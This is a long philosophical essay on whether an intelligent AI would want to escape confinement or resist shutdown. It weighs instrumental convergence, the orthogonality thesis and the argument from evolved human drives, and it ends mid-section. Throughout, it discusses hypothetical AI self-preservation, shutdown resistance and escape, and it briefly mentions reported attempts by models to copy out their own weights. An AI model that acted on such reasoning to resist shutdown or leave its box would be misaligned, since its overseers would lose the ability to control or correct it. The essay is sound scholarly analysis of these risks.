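# Would an Intelligent Machine Want to Escape? Intelligence, Goals and Human Motives

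## The question and the terms it uses

Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades about whether a sufficiently intelligent machine would try to escape from the people who run it. The question is partly philosophical, because it concerns what intelligence is and whether motives come with it. It also matters to engineers, because companies now build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that plan and act with little supervision.

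Most of the dispute arises even in a simple case. Suppose engineers keep a very capable system on a single computer with no outside connection, and it does nothing except answer the questions people type in, about chemistry, tax law or bridges. The literature calls such a machine an Oracle AI. *Thinking inside the box*, a paper on how to control one, defines it as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". The question is why such a machine would want to leave.

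Sceptics conclude that an intelligent machine would not want to escape, because that wish comes from drives that evolution gave to animals and that a machine lacks. The philosopher Maarten Boudry writes in *What Does AI Want?* that today's systems would sit there impassively for ever if nobody asked them anything.

People who worry about escape conclude that a machine with none of those drives, and with quite inhuman goals, could still have a reason to leave, because staying might hinder its goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the parallel point about shutdown: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, a sceptical essay, repeats his line.

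### Wants, goals and drives

Part of this disagreement is about words, and "want" is the one most likely to cause confusion. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) writes of an AI's goals, fears and reasons, but adds that readers may take these as metaphors. His argument requires only that a system able to carry out complex plans in pursuit of an objective will act as if it had such states. Wanting to escape can be understood the same way. A system wants to leave if it would choose leaving over staying when both were possible, whether or not it would feel anything while choosing.

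*Intelligence* means skill at finding ways to achieve goals across many situations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes it as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A system that could plan a delivery route, a siege and a dinner party equally well would be highly intelligent in this sense, but we could not infer from its intelligence which of them it wanted to bring about. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have in mind a richer general intelligence that includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and change them, according to Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) in *Artificial Intelligence*. The choice of meaning matters because if having sensible goals is part of being "intelligent", then an intelligent machine with bizarre goals is impossible by definition, and we have learned nothing about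 what engineers could build.

A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system whose final goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Getting money could be an instrumental goal for this system, because it could use the money to hire research assistants or pay for computers that search for proofs. The two kinds of goal differ in whether the agent would still pursue the thing if it stopped being useful. This system would stop pursuing money if money no longer helped it prove theorems.

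The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Survival is the most important example for this question. Bostrom observes that humans often seem to place some final value on their own survival, whereas a designer could build an artificial agent that values its survival only as a means.

A *drive* is a built-in motive that acts without being derived from another goal. Hunger is a clear example, because people don't become hungry by working out that eating would serve some plan. The word is also used in the literature in nearly the opposite sense. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would show "basic AI drives", including self-preservation. He meant tendencies that will be present unless somebody counteracts them. Bostrom objects that the term suggests a felt urge that willpower may or may not resist. He points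 out that nobody speaks of a human "drive" to fill out a tax return, although filing taxes serves almost everyone's other goals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, also takes Omohundro's phrase to mean proposed tendencies of behaviour rather than biological instincts. Omohundro's drives are mostly instrumental goals in the vocabulary set out above.

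### Agents and boxes

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions by their expected effect on its goals. The usual way to make this precise is *expected utility*: take the value of each possible outcome, multiply it by the outcome's probability, and sum the results. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the action and U(*o*) is the outcome's value to the agent. Take a chess program that values a win at 1, a draw at 0.5 and a loss at 0. One move gives it a 50% chance of winning and a 30% chance of drawing, so the expected utility is 0.65. Another gives a 40% chance of winning and otherwise a certain draw, which comes to 0.70. The program plays the second move, and in doing so it behaves as an agent. A spelling checker that underlines every word missing from its dictionary does not, however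 useful it may be. It is not obvious which of the two the Oracle AI resembles. It might choose each answer for the effect the answer will have, or it might simply produce answers.

*The box* is any arrangement that confines an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on AI risks, distinguishes two things that a box can restrict. Access covers the channels through which a system can affect the world, such as an internet connection. Permissions are its authorisations to take particular actions, such as running code or making payments. The Oracle AI's offline computer restricts its access, while an office assistant that may read a company's email but not send any is restricted by its permissions. A system might therefore leave the box by copying itself to another machine or, without going anywhere, by getting hold of a password.

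### The prisoner and the courier

Suppose a prisoner and a courier are locked in the same room. Both want to get out, and both may try the window. The prisoner hates captivity, so the prisoner's wish to leave comes from a drive. The courier doesn't mind the room but must deliver a parcel across town by noon. The courier's wish to leave is a derived reason, because it follows from the delivery and the locked door.

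Moving the deadline to next week may remove the courier's wish to leave, but not the prisoner's. The courier may also lose that wish if a colleague takes the parcel or the recipient comes to the door to collect it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists similar conditions that could remove a machine's reason to keep running: the task may already be complete, another system may take it over, or the standard by which the machine ranks outcomes may favour accepting an authorised interruption.

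How readily the courier would accept a substitute depends on its exact goal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines a goal as a desired state of the world, or a set of them. By that definition, the courier's goal might be only that the parcel arrives, no matter who carries it. But *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal identity of AI agents, points out that many of an agent's goals may refer to the agent itself. An agent may want to be the one who pleases users, not just want users to be pleased. A courier that wanted to deliver the parcel itself would be less willing to hand it over.

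The distinction also affects what the people outside the room should do. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Cheng Siong Chin (2026) argues that if the motive were internal to the system, they would need to restrain its internal state, but if the behaviour follows from the task and its setting, they need to change the task, the information, the available actions or the supervision. In the room example, a hatch would solve the problem for someone who needs to get the parcel out, but not for a prisoner.

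Sceptics usually argue that a machine is not like the prisoner, which leaves open whether it is like the courier. A convincing description of the courier does not show that any actual machine has a goal like the courier's. A system might also produce escape-like behaviour with no goal behind it, because a situation resembles something in its training. Observers may be unable to tell which explanation is correct. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that existing experiments cannot yet separate instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns of behaviour that the test scenarios trigger.

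### Four questions

"Would an intelligent machine want to escape?" runs together at least four questions, and a person can answer them in almost any combination.

1. Does intelligence fix what a system wants? Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, amounts to a "no".
2. Does a capable system have to want anything? Perhaps a machine could be excellent at chemistry in the way that a calculator is excellent at division.
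3. Does a given goal provide a reason to leave? The instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, bears on this one.
4. Do the systems that people actually build have goals of that kind?

Bales and colleagues show that answering one of these questions does little to settle the others. They note that both theses assume AI systems will have goals of some sort, which is a separate and disputed claim. They also take up AI researcher Ben Goertzel's point that the goals of future systems will depend on human intentions, technical limits and training methods. Most possible goals might give a system a reason to resist control, but that could be irrelevant if the goals engineers produce are untypical.

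An agent can also have a reason to do something and still not do it. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have several final goals. Suppose the Oracle AI cares about curing diseases and also about respecting its operators' wishes. Escaping might serve the first goal and violate the second. Knowing that escape is useful for curing diseases is then not enough to predict what the AI would do, because that also depends on how much weight it gives each goal.

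Much of the confusion in popular versions of the debate comes from treating the answer to one question as the answer to another. The observation that computers have no craving for freedom is about the motives of real systems, and it does not settle whether an ordinary task could give a machine a reason to escape. Showing that an imaginary paperclip-maker would break out covers only one goal, and does not establish that anyone is building a machine with that goal.

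### Wanting to leave and being able to

Whether a machine could escape is a separate question from whether it would want to. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) replied to the engineer Eric Drexler, who held that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine "yourself locked in your home", with masters outside who think a million times more slowly than you do, and argued that over years of your own time you would surely find a way to escape. His argument is about ability, but by putting the reader in the machine's place he also assumes a motive without saying so, because a human who imagines being locked in at home will naturally imagine wanting to get out. Later in the essay Vinge allows that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one descended from "fang and talon",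 but he does not consider whether it would want to escape.

Researchers on AI risk now use *propensity* to mean what a system tends to do when it has a choice, as opposed to what it is able to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions for losing control of an AI: the system must have the capabilities, it must have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the study of propensities as finding out how often and why systems use the capabilities that could undermine control.

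The dispute is about a machine's propensity to escape, and above all about its reasons. The fact that a system stays in its box is, by itself, weak evidence of either, because the system may have no reason to leave, or an excellent reason but no way out.

### Leaving the box and avoiding shutdown

Russell's line about coffee concerns a machine that somebody switches off, whereas the Oracle AI is a machine that somebody has locked in. Writers move between these cases so freely that readers can easily miss the difference.

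*Self-preservation* means acting to stay in operation, whether from a drive or to serve another goal. *Shutdown resistance* means behaviour that prevents or delays a system's shutdown, whatever the cause. A program that freezes and stops responding to the quit command shows shutdown resistance, even though it has no motive.

A system can have reason to avoid shutdown but none to leave. Chin's example is a chess program whose only purpose is to win. It would have reason to stay on until the end of the game, but everything it needs to win is already inside the box. A system could also have reason to leave but none to avoid shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers a related arrangement, in which the off switch lies just outside an inner sandbox, a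 closed environment for running software. Such a system would have reason to break out of the sandbox to reach the switch.

Arguments about shutdown often serve as arguments about escape, partly because they have the same form. A locked door and an off switch can both stand between an agent and its goal. Leaving is also a way to avoid shutdown, because a copy on another machine survives when the operators turn off the original. Another reason is that shutdown is easier to state precisely. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) gives three conditions: the agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. There is no equally compact statement for a box, which may consist of anything from a missing cable to a list of permissions.

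Evidence about resisting shutdown also gets pooled with evidence about escape. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* considers two studies under the single heading of self-preservation. One is about resistance to shutdown, and the other recorded, among other things, a model's attempts to copy out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Singapore Consensus lists shutdown resistance and autonomous replication separately, which seems preferable for the question of motive. Inferring that a machine would leave from the fact that it would avoid shutdown requires a further assumption, that staying inside endangers its operation or that its goal requires something outside.

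According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a system has a reason to avoid shutdown when V(continue) > V(stop), where V is the value that the system's own standard assigns to each course of action after counting all consequences and costs. Such a system prefers to continue, but it resists shutdown only if it also has actions available that could affect the shutdown and a policy of taking them.

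It may be unclear what the system would be resisting. Bostrom notes that software agents can make exact copies of themselves, so preserving one particular copy need not matter much to them. *How to Count AIs* argues that whether an AI agent resists shutdown depends both on what counts as shutdown and on what the agent treats as shutdown. If a thousand copies of a program are working on the same theorem and an operator stops one of them, the operator has shut something down but may not have set back the proof.

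## The argument from human drives: sex, status and dominance

The best-known reason for thinking that a machine would not be like the prisoner concerns where human wants come from. The argument has six steps:

1. People want sex, status and freedom because natural selection built drives for those things into their ancestors.
2. These drives are not products of intelligence.
3. An AI system did not evolve.
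4. So an AI system would lack these drives, however intelligent it became.
5. The wish to escape from one's keepers, or to rule over them, belongs to the same family of drives.
6. So an intelligent AI system would not want to escape or to rule.

Writers seldom state the argument in full, and they usually leave the fifth step unstated. The comparison with sex gives the argument much of its appeal. Nobody expects tax software to develop sexual desire, even if it becomes more intelligent. If sexual desire does not come with intelligence, it is natural to ask why a wish to survive or to be free should.

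### Pinker, LeCun and Zador

In 2015 the psychologist Steven Pinker complained on the website Edge that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Both sides came to cite the passage regularly, and *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), an article urging readers to take AI seriously, quotes it at length. Pinker understands intelligence much as Bostrom does, as skill at finding the means to a goal. The goal itself must come from somewhere else, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something".

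A later essay by Pinker, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, explains why people confuse the two. Human intelligence is a product of natural selection, a competitive process, so in human brains reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources. Pinker thinks it is a mistake to treat a circuit in the brain of one primate species as the nature of intelligence in general.

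The fullest popular statement of the argument is *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argue that intelligence, like horns, can help an animal dominate others but does not make it want to. In their view, intelligence and the drive to dominate seem linked because the clever among our violent primate ancestors did well in contests for rank and left more offspring. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

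Pinker asked why robots would want to depose their masters, massacre bystanders or take over the world, all of which involve overpowering people. In their essay, LeCun and Zador add the wish to survive, which they treat as the root of the wish to dominate. Neither text discusses a machine that wants to be somewhere else but has no interest in ruling anyone.

LeCun still has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He also blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'I think he's completely deluded'*. A leak can explain how an agent got out but not why it left, and the argument from drives has to answer that question about motive.

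### How sex and status work as drives

Sex is the clearest case of a drive that does not derive from another aim. Natural selection favoured sexual desire because it led to offspring, but people do not desire sex as a step towards offspring. A couple using contraception want sex while trying to prevent conception. Boudry argues more generally in the essay on HAL 9000 for Human Progress that no organism needs to want to spread its genes, because evolution supplied more immediate goals, such as food, safety, sex and status, and pursuing them usually spread those genes in the environments where the organism's ancestors lived.

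Status is harder to classify. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines it as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that a person receives from others. The paper reviews research from psychology, economics, public health and other fields to see whether people want status as an end in itself. One of its tests is whether the desire for status is really a desire for acceptance, as some psychologists believe.

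They conclude that it is not. In studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people with higher status reported greater well-being, even after the researchers controlled for how accepted and liked people felt. When business students graduated and started jobs, well-being rose among those who gained status and fell among those who lost it. A survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries found that feeling respected predicted people's long-term positive and negative feelings better than the satisfaction of any other need it covered.

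This evidence does more to rule out the need for acceptance than to rule out ordinary self-interest as the reason people want status. Anderson and colleagues point out that high status brings influence over joint decisions and better access to scarce resources. Even a reader who rejects evolutionary explanations, they add, should expect such rewards to make people pursue status. Perhaps people learn to want status for these rewards, much as they learn to want money. If so, the first step of the sceptic's argument is less secure for status than for sex.

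A rival account treats status-seeking as an innate social instinct. It holds that the brain produces a small reward whenever someone we like or admire seems pleased with us, and a fainter one when we merely imagine that they are. The pleasure does not depend on calculating benefits. A compliment from a stranger on a train can cheer a person up for the rest of the day, although the stranger will never do them any favours. An instinct would also explain why people in the same town, with much the same to gain from a good reputation, differ in how much they care about one, as they differ in appetite. This evidence does not settle the question, since people in the same town also have different upbringings, and both accounts can be partly right.

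The strength of such motives seems to have little to do with intelligence. Anderson and colleagues allow that genes or early experience can make some people want status more than others, even if everyone wants it to some degree. *Personality and intelligence*, a study of twins, compared IQ scores with seven dimensions of personality. Persistence correlated weakly with IQ (*r* = 0.26, about 7% of the variance), while the three dimensions of character, including cooperativeness, had no significant correlation with any of the intelligence scales. None of the seven dimensions directly measures the desire for status, so the study supports the sceptic's second step only indirectly, though it fits the everyday observation that equally clever people can want very different things.

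Drives also persist when they damage a person's other aims. A politician may risk a career for an affair, and a surgeon who badly wants a patient to live may put off asking a colleague for help because asking looks weak. The courier's wish to get through the window, by contrast, lasts only as long as the errand.

### Orangutans, elephants and the wish to rule

LeCun and Zador use other intelligent animals to argue that a drive for dominance does not come with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans mostly live alone. The females do not seek dominance, and the males occasionally fight over access to them. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence, and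 suggest that if people had evolved from elephants or orangutans, they might associate intelligence with cooperation rather than dominance.

LeCun says in a later interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, that the desire to dominate belongs to species that are both social and hierarchical. He says that orangutans, which are not social, have no desire to dominate anybody, and that the humans who want to lead are mostly not the most intelligent.

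Dominance is less prominent in orangutans than in other great apes, but it is not absent. *Whither dominance?* (Altschul, 2024) reviews research on dominance as a personality trait in primates, meaning a stable tendency to strive for high rank. In statistical analyses of personality, dominance is the most prominent dimension in every great ape except the orangutan, in which it comes second to extraversion. Even orangutans have lopsided relationships in which one animal shows its power over another.

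The weaker comparison still supports the sceptic, and humans may be a better example than orangutans. Altschul describes egalitarian societies, such as the Hadza of Tanzania, whose norms discourage hoarding and displays of authority. Industrial societies have steep hierarchies of income and wealth. People in both have the same kind of brain, so human intelligence does not by itself determine how much some people dominate others. But egalitarian groups restrain would-be rulers by shunning, exiling and sometimes killing them, which suggests that some of their members still want to rule.

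These comparisons show that the desire for dominance can vary while intelligence stays roughly the same. That is enough to support the second step of the argument, though this step was probably never the weak one. The comparisons cannot show what an intelligence that did not evolve would want, because every animal in them evolved.

The comparisons also concern the desire to dominate, which is different from the desire to escape. An orangutan that doesn't want subordinates may still want to get out of its cage. Boudry quotes Pinker's joke that we already know of an advanced form of intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer: "They're called women." In a footnote, Boudry adds that women still have a strong instinct for self-preservation and won't let anyone tamper with their goals. Boudry attributes this to evolution too, but concedes that an agent can lack the urge to conquer and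 still resist being killed or altered.

Status and dominance are less closely linked than the sceptic's argument suggests. Anderson and colleagues left dominance, in the sense of influence gained through fear and intimidation, out of their review, and remark that few if any scholars have proposed a fundamental human need for it. People seem to want respect that others give freely, and others tend to give it to those who look both competent and willing to help. A machine that somehow acquired the human desire for status might therefore want to please people rather than rule them. But we could not rely on this because, as Altschul notes, people who seek prestige also tend to be domineering.

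### Drives from somewhere other than evolution

The fourth step, that an AI system would lack human drives, does not follow from the first three alone, because it also assumes that nothing except evolution puts drives into a machine. LeCun does not seem to believe that assumption. In posts collected in Futurism's *Yann Thoughts*, he wrote that evolution gave humans hardwired drives for dominance or submission, and that "AI assistants will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate."

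This is a different argument from the one in *Don't Fear the Terminator*. If engineers can install a drive to submit, they can install other drives, on purpose or by accident. The docility of machines then depends on how well the engineers do their work, and no longer follows from the fact that machines did not evolve. (Whether training instils anything like a drive is a question about particular methods, which nobody can answer from evolutionary theory alone.)

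LeCun supports his prediction with an analogy to political, business and military leaders, who often have staff cleverer than they are and do not feel threatened by them. The analogy shows that a clever person can be content in a subordinate position. But salaries, laws and a lifetime among other people also keep human staff in that position, and it isn't clear which of these would have a counterpart in a machine.

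The sceptic can accept all this and still make the more modest claim that an AI system *need not* have human drives. This claim is well supported, because the definition of intelligence doesn't include lust, envy or pride, and nobody has identified a reason why skill at planning should produce them. But it leaves open whether a highly intelligent machine with no human drives could still want to stay in operation or escape.

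### Four things people want

To conclude that a machine without drives could not want survival or freedom, the sceptic needs the fifth step, that an agent can want these only through a drive. But people want plenty of things, such as passports, purely as a means to other goals. If survival or freedom is useful in the same way, a machine without drives might want it too.

*Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a short reply to LeCun on the forum LessWrong, objects that an AI without a dominance instinct could still try to dominate, because control over others would help it achieve whatever objective it had. Stuart Russell had made a similar point to LeCun in a public exchange in 2019.

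The objection applies to some human wants more than others. We can see this by imagining a system whose only goal is to translate every surviving cuneiform tablet. It has no human drives, and it chooses its actions by their expected effect on the translations. For each thing in the sceptic's argument, we can ask whether it would help the system translate the tablets.

The sceptic is right that the machine would have no use for sex, which would not help it read a damaged line or date a king's reign. At most it might exploit people's interest in sex, say by flirting with a curator to get a better photograph, and even then it would gain nothing by wanting sex itself.

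The translator could have good reason to look after its reputation. Museums would be more willing to send photographs to a translator whose work they respected, and scholars who trusted its readings would have less reason to interrupt it. But its interest in status would differ from the human one. *Striving for superiority* reports a laboratory experiment with 226 participants, in which people felt better when they alone had high status than when everybody had it. The translator would lose nothing if every other translator enjoyed the same respect, unless they were competing for the same photographs. It would also work under a false name if anonymity brought in more tablets, which few ambitious scholars would do.

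Survival, in the sense of staying in operation, is much more directly useful to the translator. If somebody switches it off halfway through, half the tablets may remain untranslated. It would have the same reason to stay on if its goal were to catalogue beetles or predict floods, because it could do neither while switched off. As in the courier's case, this reason lapses if the job is done or somebody else takes it over, whereas a person's fear of death generally persists.

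The value of freedom to the translator depends most on circumstances. If its computer already holds photographs of every tablet and all the dictionaries and processing power it could use, it would gain nothing from access to the outside world. If a third of the tablets are in private collections and have never been photographed, an internet connection or the freedom to write to collectors would be valuable for obtaining the missing texts, but the translator would still not object to confinement itself.

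Natural selection therefore explains the human desires for both sex and survival, but sex and survival are good for quite different things. The fifth step of the argument treats this shared origin in humans as the only possible one, but the desires for survival and freedom could have at least one other.

Boudry mentions well-known exceptions to the rule that animals try to stay alive, such as the honeybee that dies when it stings. These exceptions suggest that, over many generations, natural selection favoured a survival drive only where staying alive helped the genes to spread. A machine that had not evolved might still recognise that staying in operation was useful, if it could reason about its own situation.

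Both Pinker and Boudry know of this objection, and neither answers it by appealing to the absence of drives. Pinker separates the danger of a machine that single-mindedly pursues a goal from that of one that lusts for power, and he dismisses both. He thinks the first requires designers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to give it control without testing it. Pinker also thinks it requires a machine that can rearrange matter but misunderstands a simple request. This second point is in tension with his own principle that being smart is not the same as wanting something, since by that principle a machine could understand what its designers meant and still not want it. His point about testing is stronger, but it depends on how careful engineers will be, not on how evolution shaped primates.

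Boudry grants that the objection involves no malice or lust for power, "just a thin layer of means–end reasoning". He replies that machines need not have the lasting, all-purpose goals that would prompt such reasoning. His example is a chess program, which chooses moves that lead towards checkmate but does not resist being switched off one move before it wins. Evolution is still relevant to this reply, because Boudry thinks lasting goals are typical of evolved creatures. But his argument now depends on the machine having no goal beyond the game it is playing, rather than on its lacking lust, pride or the fear of death.

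## The case that intelligence and final goals are separable

Many people who fear intelligent machines also start from Pinker's point that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis expresses the same idea. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, the thesis is that nearly every point on the graph is a possible agent.

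Bostrom writes "more or less" because there are exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. An agent may also need enough processing power to connect a goal to its decisions before it can count as having that goal. And an agent that wants to be unintelligent, and can modify itself, will not stay intelligent for long. These exceptions rule out only a few unusual combinations of intelligence and goals, and they still allow a brilliant machine to have a pointless goal.

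The thesis is about intelligence, which Bostrom distinguishes from rationality with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom does not need to decide whether it is, because the man could still be excellent at planning, including scheduling dental surgery for Tuesdays.

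### One planner, two employers

To illustrate the thesis, suppose a small program controls the water in a field. In the morning it can open a gate from the reservoir or leave it shut, and in the afternoon it can do the same with the field's drain. It correctly predicts how deep the water will be by evening in each of the four cases.

The program plans backwards. For each morning choice, it finds the better of the two possible afternoon choices. It then picks the morning choice that leads to the better outcome. A separate list of values determines which outcomes are better, and two employers supply different lists. A rice farmer wants the field under water, so the value of each outcome is the water's depth in centimetres. An archaeologist wants the field dry for digging, so each value is the negative of that depth.

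| Morning | Afternoon | Depth by evening | Value to the farmer | Value to the archaeologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the gate | Leave the drain shut | 30 cm | 30 | −30 |
| Open the gate | Open the drain | 10 cm | 10 | −10 |
| Leave the gate shut | Leave the drain shut | 5 cm | 5 | −5 |
| Leave the gate shut | Open the drain | 0 cm | 0 | 0 |

With the farmer's values, the best continuation is worth 30 after opening the gate and 5 after leaving it shut, so the program opens the gate and leaves the drain shut. With the archaeologist's values, the best continuation is worth −10 after opening the gate and 0 after leaving it shut, so the program leaves the gate shut and opens the drain. Both actions are reversed, although the search code is the same.

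If the program learned to forecast rain, it could serve both employers better, keeping the farmer's field wetter and the archaeologist's drier, but it would not become more inclined to favour rice. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a long defence of the thesis, Stuart Armstrong notes that the thesis would be trivially true for an AI built this way, since a programmer could simply replace one set of values with another.

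### When a system learns its goals and skills together

Separation looks easy in the example because the programmer wrote the values and the search as separate pieces. Armstrong says that neural networks, evolved programs and humans need not have this structure. A neural network acquires its abilities through training, which adjusts a huge collection of numbers, and there may be no single place where an engineer could insert a minus sign.

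Jessica Taylor, a critic of the thesis, gives an example from the game Minecraft in a comment on *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*. Suppose trainers use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to produce a program that can finish the game. Rewarding it only for finishing fails in practice. Rewarding it for exploring and collecting resources works much better, even though the trainers don't care about either for its own sake. Taylor concludes that reinforcement learning is not orthogonal, because some goals produce more capable agents than others, but allows that some other kind of system might combine any goal with any level of skill.

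Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference article that defends the thesis, argues that an agent can explore without valuing exploration. A machine that wanted only paperclips could do excellent science without any curiosity, provided it understood that research now would lead to more paperclips later. This is compatible with Taylor's example, because the paperclip-maker already understands why exploring is useful, while the Minecraft player starts out knowing nothing and needs some other incentive to explore until it learns. Taylor's objection is therefore stronger against the idea that any training method could instil any goal than against the idea that a finished agent could have any goal.

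*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects more broadly that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. A bee, for example, knows a great deal about flowers, which it needs for food. The paper therefore rejects an absolute separation between intelligence and values as unrealistic. But a skill acquired for one purpose may also serve others. A chemist who studied poisons to treat patients could use the same knowledge to poison them.

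An experiment on language models, the systems behind chatbots, suggests that training can change a model's learned character while preserving most of its skills. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues trained three small models to adopt each of 11 personas, including a loving one and a malicious one that hid harmful advice behind apparent helpfulness. One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 67.4% on a broad test of knowledge before this training, 65.3% with the loving persona and 53.9% with the malicious one. Some of the malicious persona's wrong answers may reflect the persona rather than lost knowledge, because its description told the model to give plausible but misleading information. On the same test another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, lost less than one percentage point when it became malicious, though it lost more on some other tests. A persona is not a final goal,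 and all three models were small, so this experiment is only a rough counterpart to changing the planner's values.

### Hume and the source of ends

The idea that reasoning does not supply its own goals is much older than computers. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. For example, someone who believes it is raining will fetch an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. Hume also complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how they got there.

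Bostrom uses Hume's view to answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent might acquire beliefs, for instance about right and wrong, that would motivate it whatever its original goals were. If Hume was right, this could not happen, because no belief motivates by itself.

Philosophers still disagree about whether Hume was right, but Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate action on their own. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. Engineers might also build a system that steers events towards some outcome without having anything that works like a belief or a desire.

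John Danaher assesses these replies in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014). He expects staunch moral realists, who think there are moral facts to discover, to deny that other desires could override true moral beliefs. He also finds it hard to imagine an AI with nothing like beliefs or desires. He thinks the remaining reply is harder to defeat, because being good at getting what one wants may not require true beliefs about every subject. The field planner, for instance, doesn't need a view on whether rice matters more than archaeology.

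### Possible, buildable and equally likely

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims:

1. Highly intelligent agents with almost any final goal are possible.
2. People could build such agents, if they could build highly intelligent machines at all.
3. A highly intelligent machine is equally likely to have any of the possible goals.

Bostrom claims only that such agents are possible. In a footnote, he says the thesis does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent a particular goal, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence. According to Arbital, the thesis requires at least one suitable agent among all possible designs, but does not require every design to work with every goal.

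The claim that all goals are equally likely would be much more alarming. If an AI's goal were a random draw from all possible goals, and very few of those were compatible with human survival, disaster would be almost certain. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people often wrongly infer something like this from the claim of possibility. The name may contribute to the mistake, since many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". When the post's author asked readers what the thesis implies, 14 out of 16 chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. But in a differently worded poll, 10 out of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility, so the polls are only weak evidence of confusion.

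Even if an intelligent machine could have almost any final goal, some goals may be more likely than others. A printing press can print any sequence of letters, and almost all such sequences are gibberish, but presses mostly print sentences because people choose what to print. Armstrong, much like Goertzel, expects the builders of the first advanced AIs to aim at a narrow range of goals. Bostrom does not treat all goals as equally likely either. He thinks it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human values. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a more modest conclusion, that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal.

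In language models, capability and stated preferences seem related. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to choose between two outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They found that more capable models had more similar preferences. At least for models of this kind, this is evidence against the claim that all combinations of intelligence and goals are equally likely, but not against the claim that they are all possible. This is especially so if Mazeika and colleagues are right to suspect that the preferences converge because the models' training data overlap, since different data might then have produced equally capable models with other preferences.

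Some critics accept that intelligence and final goals are separable in principle. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) concedes that a highly intelligent machine devoted to making paperclips could exist in theory, but disputes that arbitrary goals would plausibly persist through realistic training, self-modification and competition.

### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong tries to extend the argument from what is possible to what people could build. He concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, so he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less efficient, and goals too complex to use, such as one that would take an agent twenty years to check. He then needs to argue only about highly intelligent agents, because anyone who could build one could also make it less intelligent.

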